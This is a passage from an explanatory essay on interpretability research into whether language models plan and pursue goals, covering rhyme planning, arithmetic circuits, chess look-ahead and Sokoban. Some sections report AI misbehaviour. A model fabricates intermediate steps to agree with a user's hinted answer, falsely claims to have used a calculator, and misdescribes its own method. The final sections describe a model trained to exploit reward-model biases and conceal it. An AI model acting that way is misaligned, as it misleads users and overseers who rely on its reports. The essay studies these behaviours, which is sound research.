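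The direction for "accountant" might also point towards "an", since the two words often occur together. To test whether this explained the effect, the researchers repeated the experiment with all the other features frozen, so that the accountant features could act on the output only directly. The effect became much weaker, which suggests that most of the influence passes through intermediate features such as those for "say 'an'".

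The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word. That explanation is less plausible for the study's second task, in which "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is 1". Models with 8B or more parameters chose "is" every time, and boosting or removing features for the number again changed the choice of verb.

The smaller models produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but did not use the result to choose the verb, so working out an answer and preparing for it are separate abilities. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, small models still gave the right number, whereas the 14B and 32B models often changed the number to agree with the verb. The third section suggested that a system with a goal should find another way to the same ending when its usual route is blocked. By that test, the large models' switch to a wrong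 number that fits the verb counts against crediting them with a firm aim of stating the right number, even though they plan better than the small ones.

One-word planning also seems to vary by task. On a similar Spanish task, where the model must choose between "el" and "la", the interventions had little effect, and the researchers found few features for the upcoming noun.

Maar and colleagues tested a similar ability with questions whose answers were nouns such as "eye" and "heart". They steered the models at or near the end of the question towards the other noun of a pair, and all 23 models shifted towards the article that the new noun requires. This result is compatible with the failure of the smaller Qwen-3 models on "an", because a slight shift in the right direction is enough for Maar's measure, while the Qwen-3 study also measures how reliably a model gets the article right. That study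 found the beginnings of the same mechanism in the 4B and 8B models.

Steering towards "heart" might have directly raised the probability of "a", which then led the model to write the noun. Maar and colleagues tested a similar possibility in Gemma-3-27B, using questions such as how many keys are left when 4 out of 7 are lost. For that question, steering towards the answer 1 made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they typed "is" for the model without steering, it never answered "1", so steering must have changed something about the answer as well as the verb. But this was one of the better cases. Across all the test questions, steering produced the new number 9% of the time in one direction and never in the other.

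### Planning in code and improvising in verse

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Gemma-2-2B continued the line about the carrot with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers looked for a plan at every word up to "tasty" and found nothing that passed both checks. The circuit for "habit" contained one group of features for sounds such as "et" and another for compulsion ("had to grab", "must"). Features pointing to "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to produce that word. This is close to the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Haiku, in which the model combines meaning and sound only when it chooses the final word.

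This result comes from one poem, and the procedure can miss planning. It examines only MLP-layer features, and the researchers used features trained on the base model to study the instruction-tuned one. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the procedure finds nothing half the time when the model has planned and nearly always when it has improvised. Finding nothing would then lower the odds that Gemma planned this line by only about half.

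The same researchers then ran the procedure on 60 short programming tasks that the model had solved. In one of them, the model has to sort a list of pairs, each consisting of a school subject and a mark, by the mark. A correct solution contains

sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])

Python counts from 0, so x[1] is the second item in a pair. If the model stopped at sorted(marks), Python would sort by subject name instead. Once the model writes the comma after "marks", it must therefore specify what to sort by.

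The evidence for planning comes from the moment when the model has written "sorted(marks" and is about to write the comma:

1. A feature that was already active at "sorted" points towards the token "1" more than towards any other token. The model will write that "1" eight tokens after the comma.
2. The researchers subtract the feature, and the model writes a closing bracket in place of the comma.
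3. The model then ends the function without ever writing "1", and the program fails its test.

By the study's definition, the model wrote the comma partly because it was going to write "1". But to solve the task, the model must pick up from the prompt that the second item matters. A state representing "sort by the second item" might also make "1" more likely, and without that state the model would have no reason to write the comma. In that case the model would be following a requirement it had read, which takes less foresight than choosing a later token in advance.

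A second example raises more doubt about the checks themselves. The task is to compute a tetrahedral number, given by n(n+1)(n+2)/6, and the researchers trace the plan for the "2" back to a first-layer feature at the word "find" in the prompt. Task descriptions in this benchmark typically begin "Write a function to find". If this one does too, the feature could not have been a plan for the formula, because "tetrahedral" comes later and the model's computation at each word uses only that word and earlier ones. The feature nevertheless passed both checks. Subtracting it presumably disrupted the later computation in some other way.

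The procedure classified 13 of the 60 tasks as planned and 11 as improvised, and gave no clear label to the other 36. The model switched between planning and improvising even within a single program, and the researchers found no rule for when it did each.

### Whether the middle of the line prepares for the rhyme

Maar and colleagues wanted a method that would work on many models without transcoders or other trained dictionaries of features. They collected first lines for ten rhyme sounds and recorded a model's vector x at one position, such as the last word of the line. To steer from "-ick" to "-ain", they computed

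s = 1.5 × (average of x over lines ending in "-ain" − average of x over lines ending in "-ick")

Averaging over 85 lines for each sound removes most of what is specific to any one line. They then added s at that position in a new line ending in "-ick" and let the model write the next line. For each model and pair of sounds, they used the layer and position that worked best. Except for a few models that rhymed poorly even without steering, steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as unsteered ones produced the original.

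This shows forward planning in their sense. They also devised a regeneration test for backward planning. Given the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma-2-9B continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers removed the first line and the final word from examples like these, then had the model fill in the missing word. The prompt was now only "Soaring above bathed in a golden", with no first line to rhyme with and no steering. If the model still often produced "light", the words before it must have set up that ending.

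In every model, the regenerated word belonged to the intended rhyme family more often than chance. The rate was about the same for steered and unsteered lines, so steering did more than replace the last word.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports mostly negative results on almost the same question for Qwen-3. The researchers suppressed the features for the first line's rhyme sound and boosted those for another sound. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of up to 60%. The middle of the line also changed more than random variation would explain. To test whether the changed words suited the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word and let the model finish either its steered line or its original one, with the steering still on. It produced the new rhyme equally often in both cases, so the changed words had not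 made the new rhyme more likely.

The difference between the two tests may explain the different results. In the Qwen-3 test, the steering was still pushing the model towards the new sound when it chose the last word, so the middle of the line may have had little further effect. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line, so their test could detect even a slight effect from the middle words.

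A model might also pass their test without planning the rhyme. First lines that end in "night" or "light" are often about darkness, so the next line will probably be about darkness too, and a model that reaches the last word might choose "night" because it fits the subject. The chance level they used, the average frequency of the other rhyme families, would not correct for this. Steered lines keep the original first line, which helps control for subject, but the steering vector is an average over lines and may carry some of their subject matter. A better test would compare pairs of first lines on the same subject with different rhymes.

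The attribution graphs for Qwen-3 suggest how a model can rhyme without planning the line. The rhyme has little influence on how the model starts the second line. Towards the end, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line, which brings the rhyme sound forward. When the researchers boosted these features early in the line, models with more than 0.6B parameters produced the rhyme more than two words early. When they suppressed the features, rhyming accuracy fell below 20% on couplets the models had always rhymed before.

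A minority of the 14B model's couplets did involve features for a specific word, such as a "night" feature that was active before the model had finished writing "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features in ordinary stories, the 14B model wrote a coherent sentence that led up to and included the word in about 10% of cases. Qwen-3-14B may therefore sometimes plan a short phrase, but it seldom plans a whole line.

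### The line break and the last word

In Haiku, the planned word was active at the line break. *Where's the Plan?* looks for this in open models, first with probes and then with patching. The probes could predict the rhyme word from the line break, about eight tokens ahead, whereas in ordinary text probes at that distance did no better than guessing common words. In the largest model of each family, the probes also did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the new line. In Gemma-3, this gap grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model.

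For the patching experiments, the researchers used pairs of lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They ran the model on the first version, replaced its activity at one position with activity from the second, and checked whether the new line rhymed with "fear". These are the results with all layers replaced at once:

| Model | Switched after patching the last word | Switched after patching the line break |
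|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Most of the models therefore had information about the rhyme at the line break, but changing that information made almost no difference to the rhyme they wrote. This shows better than the animal experiment why decoding a future word isn't enough to show that a model planned it.

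It is also a stronger negative result than an attribution graph with no planned word, because patching replaces everything at that position, including anything a transcoder has no feature for. The result still leaves a gap, because a model could normally read both positions and follow the last word when the two disagree. Maar and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in Gemma-3-27B. The model still rhymed well when they blocked attention to only the last word or only the line break, and failed only when they blocked both.

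Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two models, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. The two studies therefore agree about the line break in the families they both tested. Maar and colleagues base their claim that planning is universal on what happens when they steer the last word.

*Where's the Plan?* traces the rhyme information at the line break in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. The researchers changed the rhyme at the last word, recorded the heads' resulting output at the line break, and inserted only that output into an otherwise normal run. The model switched rhymes 57% of the time, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole vector at the best single layer. Random sets of heads had no effect. The experiment used only five pairs of lines, and the 63% is an average over pairs that ranged from 40% to 90%.

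The heads could still be carrying only the sound of the first line. The sound "-ight" is already in the text, so a state representing it may be a record of what the model has read. "Rabbit" was not in Haiku's prompt, so the state representing it at the line break had to stand for something still to come. It therefore matters whether a study tests for a rhyme sound or a specific word.

Maar and colleagues ran one small experiment on specific words. They gave Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B a line ending in "tight" and steered at the line break towards either "light" or "night". Both words rhyme with "tight", so a state that represented only the sound could not favour one over the other. Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. The larger model can evidently use something more specific than a sound at the line break,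 but this could again be the subject of the line, because the steering vectors came from first lines written to suggest one of the two words. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge with size, which would fit the stronger effects in Haiku.

### Does steering the last word change a plan or the prompt?

Suppose a first line ends in "brick", and steering at that word makes the model write a line ending in "rain". The steering vector is the average difference in activations between lines ending in "-ain" and lines ending in "-ick", measured at the last word, so adding it may have made the model process "brick" as if it were "pain". If so, steering had the same effect as replacing the word in the text, and the model then found a rhyme in its usual way, which may or may not involve planning.

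The layers where steering works support this objection. Maar and colleagues report that last-word steering usually works best in the lower layers, where a vector still mostly reflects which word is at that position. Some of the successful examples in *Where's the Plan?* patch the last word at the very first layers, which is nearly the same as swapping the word. That study also describes these models as conditioning on the rhyme word rather than planning at the line break.

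Maar and colleagues answer a narrower version of the objection, that if all the words in a rhyme family ended in the same token, steering might only replace that token. They show that most of the rhyme words are distinct single tokens, and that the results hold when every first line ends in a single-token word. So the vector does not just swap a shared ending, but it could still make the rest of the network process "brick" as if it rhymed with "-ain" words.

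Their better reply is the regeneration test, which shows that steering also changes the middle of the line in a way that favours the new rhyme. If the model had misread "brick" and then chosen a rhyme only at the end of the line, only the end should have moved towards "-ain", apart from any effect of the subject. This is evidence that the sound of the first line shapes the middle of the second, but it doesn't show that the state at "brick" represents a coming word. The model could use the sound at each step to favour phrases that often lead to rhyming words. Maar and colleagues describe something similar in Gemma-2-9B, where two attention heads attend to the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line, but usually affect the next word only near the end.

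In the question about the keys, steering towards 1 cannot just replace one word with another, because the number 1 appears nowhere in "7 keys but 4 were lost". The training questions varied, and those with the answer 1 had mainly that answer in common. Steering might still have changed how the model represented the question, but it seems more likely to have changed a state that represents the result of the subtraction.

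A sharper test for couplets would keep the first line's last word fixed. Researchers could have a model complete many couplets whose first line ends in "light", group them by whether the second line ends in "night" or "bright", and compute the steering vector from the difference between the two groups in the model's state at "light". If adding this vector changed both the second line's last word and the words leading up to it, the state at "light" would contain more than the sound of the first line.

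### Size and further training

All three studies that compared different sizes found that larger models do better on at least some measures of planning. Maar and colleagues find weak signs of planning from 1B upwards. In Qwen-3, reliable planning of "an" first appears at 14B, and forward planning improves before backward planning as models grow. However, size alone does not determine the mechanism. Gemma-2-9B responds to steering at the line break, but the larger Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B do not.

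*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* hypothesizes that backward planning is hard to learn because each construction needs its own way of working back from the coming word. A model would then learn it only after running out of easier ways to improve its predictions, and would learn it sooner for common constructions, such as choosing between "a" and "an", than for couplets. This would explain why planning is so patchy.

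The effect of post-training is less clear. Instruction-tuned models generally score higher on Maar's rhyming measures. Among Qwen-3 models, the base versions are slightly better at choosing "an" and the instruction-tuned versions are much better at choosing "is". On the programming tasks, the base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 that the instruction-tuned version had improvised but only 7 of the 13 it had planned. If the six failures had fallen at random among the 24 tasks, the chance of all six being planned tasks would have been about 1.3%. However, the planned tasks may have been harder.

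When the base model failed, it often had a plan, but a bad one. On the tetrahedral numbers, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula. They conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice among plans rather than creating the ability to plan, but the doubts about their two checks apply here too.

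*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* predicts that reinforcement learning will matter more, because a model that generates from its own tokens must continue from a badly chosen early word. Comparing base models with instruction-tuned ones doesn't isolate that effect. Researchers would need to test a model on the same couplets before and after reinforcement learning, with everything else unchanged.

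## What circuits for arithmetic, factual recall and chess show

A couplet has many acceptable endings, so researchers looking for a plan in one have to guess what the model was aiming at. Sums, factual questions and chess puzzles are easier to study because anyone can work out which intermediate results lead to the answer and check whether the network computes them. A network that computes them is using more than surface statistics, but it need not have a goal, since a pocket calculator also computes intermediate results.

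### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "36+59=" with 95. Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph for this sum shows two parallel paths. One handles approximate size, and in it a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other handles only last digits, and in it a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to features for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

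When the group asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. They traced the 95 in this conversation too, and found the same features as before. The model had described the method that schools teach, which was not the one in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues think this happens because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add separately, through whatever changes to its weights made its answers more accurate. This supports the deflationary account of models' self-reports, though the model clearly has some method for adding.

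The last-digit feature is part of a memorised table of one-digit sums, but it is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. This weakens the deflationary reading that the model has simply stored common sums. In a list of academic references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the "6 plus 9" feature was active. When the group replaced it with a feature for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the minute at which an observation period ended. Nobody knows how the model recognises that these texts require addition.

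The model can also use a sum without stating it. Given "(4 + 5) * 3", it answers 27. The features for "4 + 5" promote the output "9", but when other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the "4 + 5" features also feed into circuits that use the 9 as an intermediate step.

### A bag of heuristics or a clock

Lindsey and colleagues worked with a few sums in one model. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied all four basic operations in four open models with 6 to 70 billion weights. They found that about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough for the models to get most answers right. Each of these neurons tends to follow a simple rule. One, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. For the problem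 226 − 68, many neurons each give 158 a little support, and no single neuron determines the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

Researchers studying arithmetic in language models sorted 91% of the important neurons into rule types that they had defined in advance. To test whether the rules mattered, they switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which that rule applied, and by less on other problems. It fell much further when they switched off neurons from the various rules that applied to a given problem. The models also made mistakes that a proper algorithm would not. On the problems they got wrong, many relevant neurons were active but gave the right answer too little support.

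Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion, although two of their three models were the same. They found that a model represents a number a roughly as

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a fitted matrix. The first entry gives the number's size. Each pair of cosine and sine works like the hand of a clock that goes round once every T steps. On the clock with ten positions, 36 puts the hand at 6, and adding 59 moves it on to 5.

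To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J, an older open model, on one sum and replaced its activity at the first number with the helix for a different number. The score of the answer that was correct for the new number rose by 7.2 at the best layer, compared with 8.3 when they inserted the model's real activity for that number. The nine quantities that describe the helix therefore capture most of what the model uses. Attention heads bring both helices to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert this into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and they accept that the clock may be one method among several.

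The two accounts may be less opposed than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a simple rule, but it could also be detecting one position on a ten-position clock. Haiku's paths fit both descriptions, since one tracks rough size and the other the last digit. Nikankin and colleagues argue that periodic features like these are real but only part of a larger mechanism. Which account is better depends on how the MLP layers rotate the clock's hands, which has not been explained. If they use one general operation, the models have an algorithm for addition, but if they use many separate rules, "bag of heuristics" is the better description.

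On either account, the models add by processing properties of the numbers, which takes more than statistics about which words tend to occur together. But neither account involves anything like an aim, because no representation of an outcome determines which steps the model takes.

### From Dallas to Austin through Texas

In the first section's graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas", a path through "Texas" runs alongside a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". The direct connection could be a memorised association between two cities that often appear together. If the model relied on it alone, the "Texas" features would not affect the answer.

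Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital". Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a version of the prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still contained "Dallas". The experiment shows that the model can get from state to capital in a separate step, but not how much the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" contributes without intervention.

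Dallas is one hand-picked prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a later Anthropic study, tests the same idea on many prompts with a different tool. It asks which words a state inside the model makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later on. For each layer, the researchers computed

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for positions t′ at or after t

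over a thousand texts, where h(t) is the vector at position t in that layer and h_final(t′) is the last layer's vector at position t′. Multiplying any vector by J and converting the result into token scores gives a ranked list of words. Because of the averaging, the list reflects what the state generally disposes the model to say, rather than what it happens to lead to in one text. Each word also gets its own direction, so researchers can swap one word for another inside the model.

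For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the answer that matched the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

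Swapping "spider" took effect in clearly earlier layers than swapping "8". If the direction for "spider" already contained some "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth. A longer calculation showed the same order. As Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, first 21, then 42 and finally 49 reached the top of the list in successive layers. The method also worked on a couplet, where replacing a planned "fight" with "light" changed the word before it from "coming" to "morning".

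The most useful result for the dispute comes from removing these states. The researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, sparing words the model was about to output. In the most severe version, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. Sonnet 4.5 also became much worse at writing sonnets and at summarising. But it could still judge the sentiment of a text, find an answer in a passage and do well on multiple-choice questions, and its predictions of ordinary text changed much less than its answers to two-step questions. Its performance on maths problems fell far less when it wrote out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results from its own text.

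A model can work in both ways on the same text. When researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model, its example of a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model uses the altered state to answer questions about the language, but evidently does not need that state to write in it.

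The tool used in these experiments covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Where swaps failed, the model may have represented the intermediate step in another way or answered the question by a shortcut.

### Working backwards from a hinted answer

Nothing in the Dallas case suggests that the model represents "Austin" first and then finds steps that lead to it. In another case that Lindsey and colleagues studied, the model does start from the answer. It has to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user says they got 4 by hand. Haiku can't calculate this cosine, at least not directly. It writes that the cosine is about 0.8, multiplies by 5 and gets 4.

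According to the attribution graph, the 0.8 comes from the hint. Features for "4" and for dividing by 5 lead to features for 0.8, and suppressing them moves the model away from that value. When the researchers changed the number in the hint, the model consistently wrote steps that ended at the new number. Its written solution appears to calculate the answer from the cosine, but the model had worked back from the answer to the cosine.

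This meets the representational standard for a goal better than most previous examples, because the hinted answer determines the earlier step exactly. For example, a hint of 3 would require the earlier step to equal 0.6.

The goal is harder to identify. Agreeing with the user is the most obvious candidate, but the model could also have learned to work backwards from the answer as a habit, with no aim that concerns the user. Solutions in textbooks and on websites nearly always contain intermediate values that fit the final answer, so a model that has seen the answer can use it to predict a missing value. Reward models that score agreeable answers higher could strengthen the same habit in post-training.

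In a comparison problem containing the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can compute, it reached the correct result whatever the hint said, although it sometimes second-guessed itself. A strong aim of agreeing with the user should have affected this problem too, whereas a habit of filling gaps with whatever fits would show up only where there is a gap. The result is only modest evidence for the habit, because it also fits a model that aims to agree with the user but gives priority to being right.

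The devaluation test from the third section would be more informative. Researchers could tell the model that the user's 4 is a known mistake, or that the user wants an independent check and will be unhappy with agreement alone. It would look like a habit if the model still worked backwards to 4, while stopping would make an aim of pleasing the user more plausible, though a good predictor of text might also stop. The existing graph can't show which explanation is right, because whether the model uses the hint seems to depend on the attention patterns, which the method doesn't explain.

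(Without a hint, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so it was probably guessing.)

### Looking ahead in chess

Chess offers a cleaner test of planning, since the best move often depends on what happens two or three moves later. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The program normally combines a neural network with a separate search through many continuations, but they used only the network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights that picks a move in one forward pass. The network treats each of the 64 squares like a token, so researchers can look for information about a future move on the square where that move would end.

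They chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version of the network does not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead should be using information about h4 while choosing the knight move. Three experiments suggest that Leela does:

- They made a small change to the position that altered the best move, and copied the resulting activity on one square into a normal run. Copying the square of the third move reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average in the tenth layer, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares had an effect of only 0.55.
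- One attention head often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.
- A simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

The optimising standard would require Leela to compare different lines of play, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that Leela considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though how much it does so varies greatly with the position.

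A network may find the right plan and still not follow it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela would choose after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output was a different move. Look-ahead worked normally in these positions, and if someone made the first move for the network, it favoured the winning moves that followed. In 97% of cases, the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning rated the correct move above the one Leela chose.

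The late layers seem biased toward safe play. Most of the missed solutions were sacrifices, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues steered it away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. These results give some independent support to the distinction between competence and performance. A tester who saw only Leela's moves might conclude that it couldn't find a checkmate in two, even though it had already found one.

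### Sokoban, and how far games carry over

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes an internal plan that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps in advance and influences them. The network also sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute before it pushes a box.

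*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how such a network builds its plan. Certain groups of units map the warehouse, each group for one direction. High activity at a square means that a box there will be pushed in that direction. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the target squares, and assigns negative values to obstacles. This is the clearest example here of a represented outcome helping to select the steps towards it, and it would be awkward to describe without mentioning targets.

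The Sokoban network is also the example least like a language model. It is recurrent, so it can apply the same weights repeatedly to improve a plan, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers per pass. It learned by reinforcement from the results of its own moves, which is feedback a language model doesn't get in pretraining.

Leela is closer to a language model because it is a transformer that computes its move in a single pass. Its developers also trained it to predict which moves the search procedure would favour, using the same kind of loss that pretraining uses for words. Someone could truthfully say that Leela only predicts moves, yet it looks ahead. This is a good counterexample to the argument that a network trained to predict cannot plan, and it shows that a network with a fixed number of layers can do some look-ahead.

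But Leela's training targets are the results of a systematic search, so predicting them well almost requires looking ahead. Human text contains the results of planning only occasionally. Chess also has exact rules, and each of these puzzles has one best line, while a sentence can continue acceptably in thousands of ways. Jenner and colleagues say their results allow no immediate conclusions about language models. Look-ahead in Leela therefore makes planning in a language model only somewhat more plausible.

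### What a mixture means for each reading

Replacing "Texas" with "California" inside Haiku produced "Sacramento", which should rarely happen if models only track which words tend to follow which. The result therefore counts against that version of the deflationary reading. To use invented numbers, the result might have a probability of 0.05 under that version and 0.7 if the model computes in steps, a ratio of 14.

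A deflationist who accepts learned rules and intermediate steps but denies aims would also give the result a probability of about 0.7. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, so the Dallas experiment should not change anyone's mind about whether the model has goals. The same is true of addition. These cases refute a crude account of text prediction, but they are not evidence that models pursue aims.

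The cosine case favours the goal-directed reading, at least within a single solution. But it would be a mistake to extend that reading to everything Haiku writes, because Sonnet 4.5 kept much of its ordinary text prediction when the states it needs for two-step questions were removed. Whether a model plans should probably be judged separately for each task, and sometimes for each prompt.

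## A concealed goal traced inside a specially trained model

When Haiku made up a cosine to match the user's answer, nobody could tell whether it was trying to agree with the user or filling a gap out of habit. Researchers can look for an aim more easily when they know in advance what it should be. Lindsey and colleagues also applied their method to a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit a list of supposed biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. For example, reward models supposedly score recipes higher when they include chocolate, so this model recommends adding chocolate to soup.

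An aim of pleasing reward models is closer to what people usually mean by a goal than a planned rhyme is. The rhyme only has to last for one line, while the aim would have to last from one conversation to the next and lead to different behaviour in each.

### A feature that is active in every dialogue

Lindsey and colleagues trained a new transcoder with 10 million features on this model. One feature represents the biases. In ordinary documents, it activates almost only on text that discusses the biases or the fictional Oxford study that describes them.

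They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements on various subjects in chat format, and the feature was active in all of them. Without the chat format, it was active in only one of the same texts, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the biases concerns poems. Five other features that seemed related to the biases were harder to interpret but followed a similar pattern, each active in 19% to 100% of the chats and at most 3% of the plain texts.

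The transcoder saw no dialogues during its own training, so the association between the feature and the chat format must come from the model. In the attribution graphs, the bias features receive direct input from features for the chat format, which surprised Lindsey and colleagues. They suggest that training tied the biases to the Assistant because this was the simplest mechanism available.

The 100 dialogues show that the state is present, but not that the model uses it. A state that is always active also cannot explain by itself why the model behaves differently in conversations about poetry and law. Lindsey and colleagues therefore traced three biased answers.

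### A verse, an emergency number and a soup

In the first example, the user asks for a one-line poem. The model writes one, then adds a short rhyme about the pleasure of having written it. Training never directly rewarded this behaviour, although reward models supposedly favour it. Lindsey and colleagues computed an attribution graph for "And", the first word of the added rhyme. In the graph, the bias features and a group of poetry features together activate features for adding something to a text that seems finished. When they suppressed the bias features, the probability of the added rhyme fell from about 48% to about 12%.

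In the second example, the user asks for some top law schools, and the model lists five and then changes the subject. Lindsey and colleagues drew 50 continuations from that point. In 21 of them (42%), the model told the user to call the emergency number 9-1-1 if they witnessed a crime, and in 28 (56%) it encouraged the user to vote. Training had rewarded the reminder to vote but not the advice about 9-1-1. With the bias features suppressed, the counts fell to 3 (6%) and 0, which are far larger drops than chance would explain.

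The law-school graph also shows how one state can lead to different behaviour. The bias features and the features for law together activate features for phrases such as "by the way", for reporting to the authorities, and for voting. The bias features are active in every dialogue, so the subject of the conversation must largely determine which bias the model acts on.

In the soup example, the user asks for the best ingredient in one word, and the model answers "Chocolate", which training had directly rewarded. Here the bias features promote the answer only weakly. Features that are active in recipes of any kind, such as those for herbs, now promote "chocolate" directly and more strongly. The model seems to have learned a habit of naming chocolate whenever the subject is cooking. The bias features still mattered, because suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables".

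Suppression completely removed the reminder to vote, even though training had rewarded it. The results therefore don't divide neatly into rewarded behaviours that became habits and unrewarded ones that relied on the general path. One possible reason is that the voting bias concerns political discussions. A question about law schools is only loosely political, so a narrow habit triggered by politics might not have been enough to produce the reminder.

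Features that are active whenever the Assistant speaks may carry other information about the Assistant, so suppressing them could make any strange addition less likely. These experiments would be more convincing if researchers also suppressed an equally strong set of features that are active in every dialogue but unrelated to the biases. If the model still added the rhyme, the effect would be specific to the biases.

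### Why it looks like a goal

The main argument for calling this a goal is that the behaviour extends beyond what the model was rewarded for. If training had only taught the model to mention chocolate and voting, that would not explain the rhymes about poems or the advice to call 9-1-1. According to Lindsey and colleagues' summary of the earlier work, the model also became more likely to act on new biases that appeared only in the prompt. They conclude that it follows a general strategy of pleasing reward models rather than repeating rewarded behaviours by rote. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion after rebuilding the model from an open Llama model, writing that it "has internalized its misaligned objective".

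That evidence is all behavioural, and several separate habits could in principle have grown stronger together. The circuit study adds evidence of a common cause. The same group of features contributes to the rhyme, the emergency number, the vote and the chocolate, and when researchers suppress those features, the model shows each behaviour less or stops.

This meets the representational standard if the features represent an outcome. The "rabbit" feature did, since it represented the word on which the line would end. A feature for "biases of reward models" represents information about what gets high scores, which is not quite the same as representing a high score. It may be more like the "Spanish" state in Sonnet 4.5, which influenced the model's answers but wasn't something the model was trying to bring about. To count as a goal, the information would have to lead to action because the action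 gets a high score, and the arrows from the bias features to the behaviour would look the same whether or not it did.

None of the three graphs gives evidence that the model scores and compares several options, so the case that it meets the optimising standard is no stronger here than it was for the couplet.

The graphs also cover only what the model does to please reward models, not its silence about doing so. Hiding an aim because exposure would interfere with it is much more sophisticated than having learned to avoid a subject. Training discouraged the model from mentioning the biases, so learned avoidance is enough to explain its silence.

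### The same results without a goal

A deflationist can say that the model learned a description of how the Assistant behaves, plus a few separate habits. A base model that has read a hundred letters by someone who always closes with a proverb will add a proverb when it continues the next letter, but few people would say that it aims to quote proverbs. Similarly, this model may predict what the Assistant will write, having learned that the Assistant is the kind of writer who adds rhymes and reminders. The bias features would then be active in every dialogue because the description applies to all of them.

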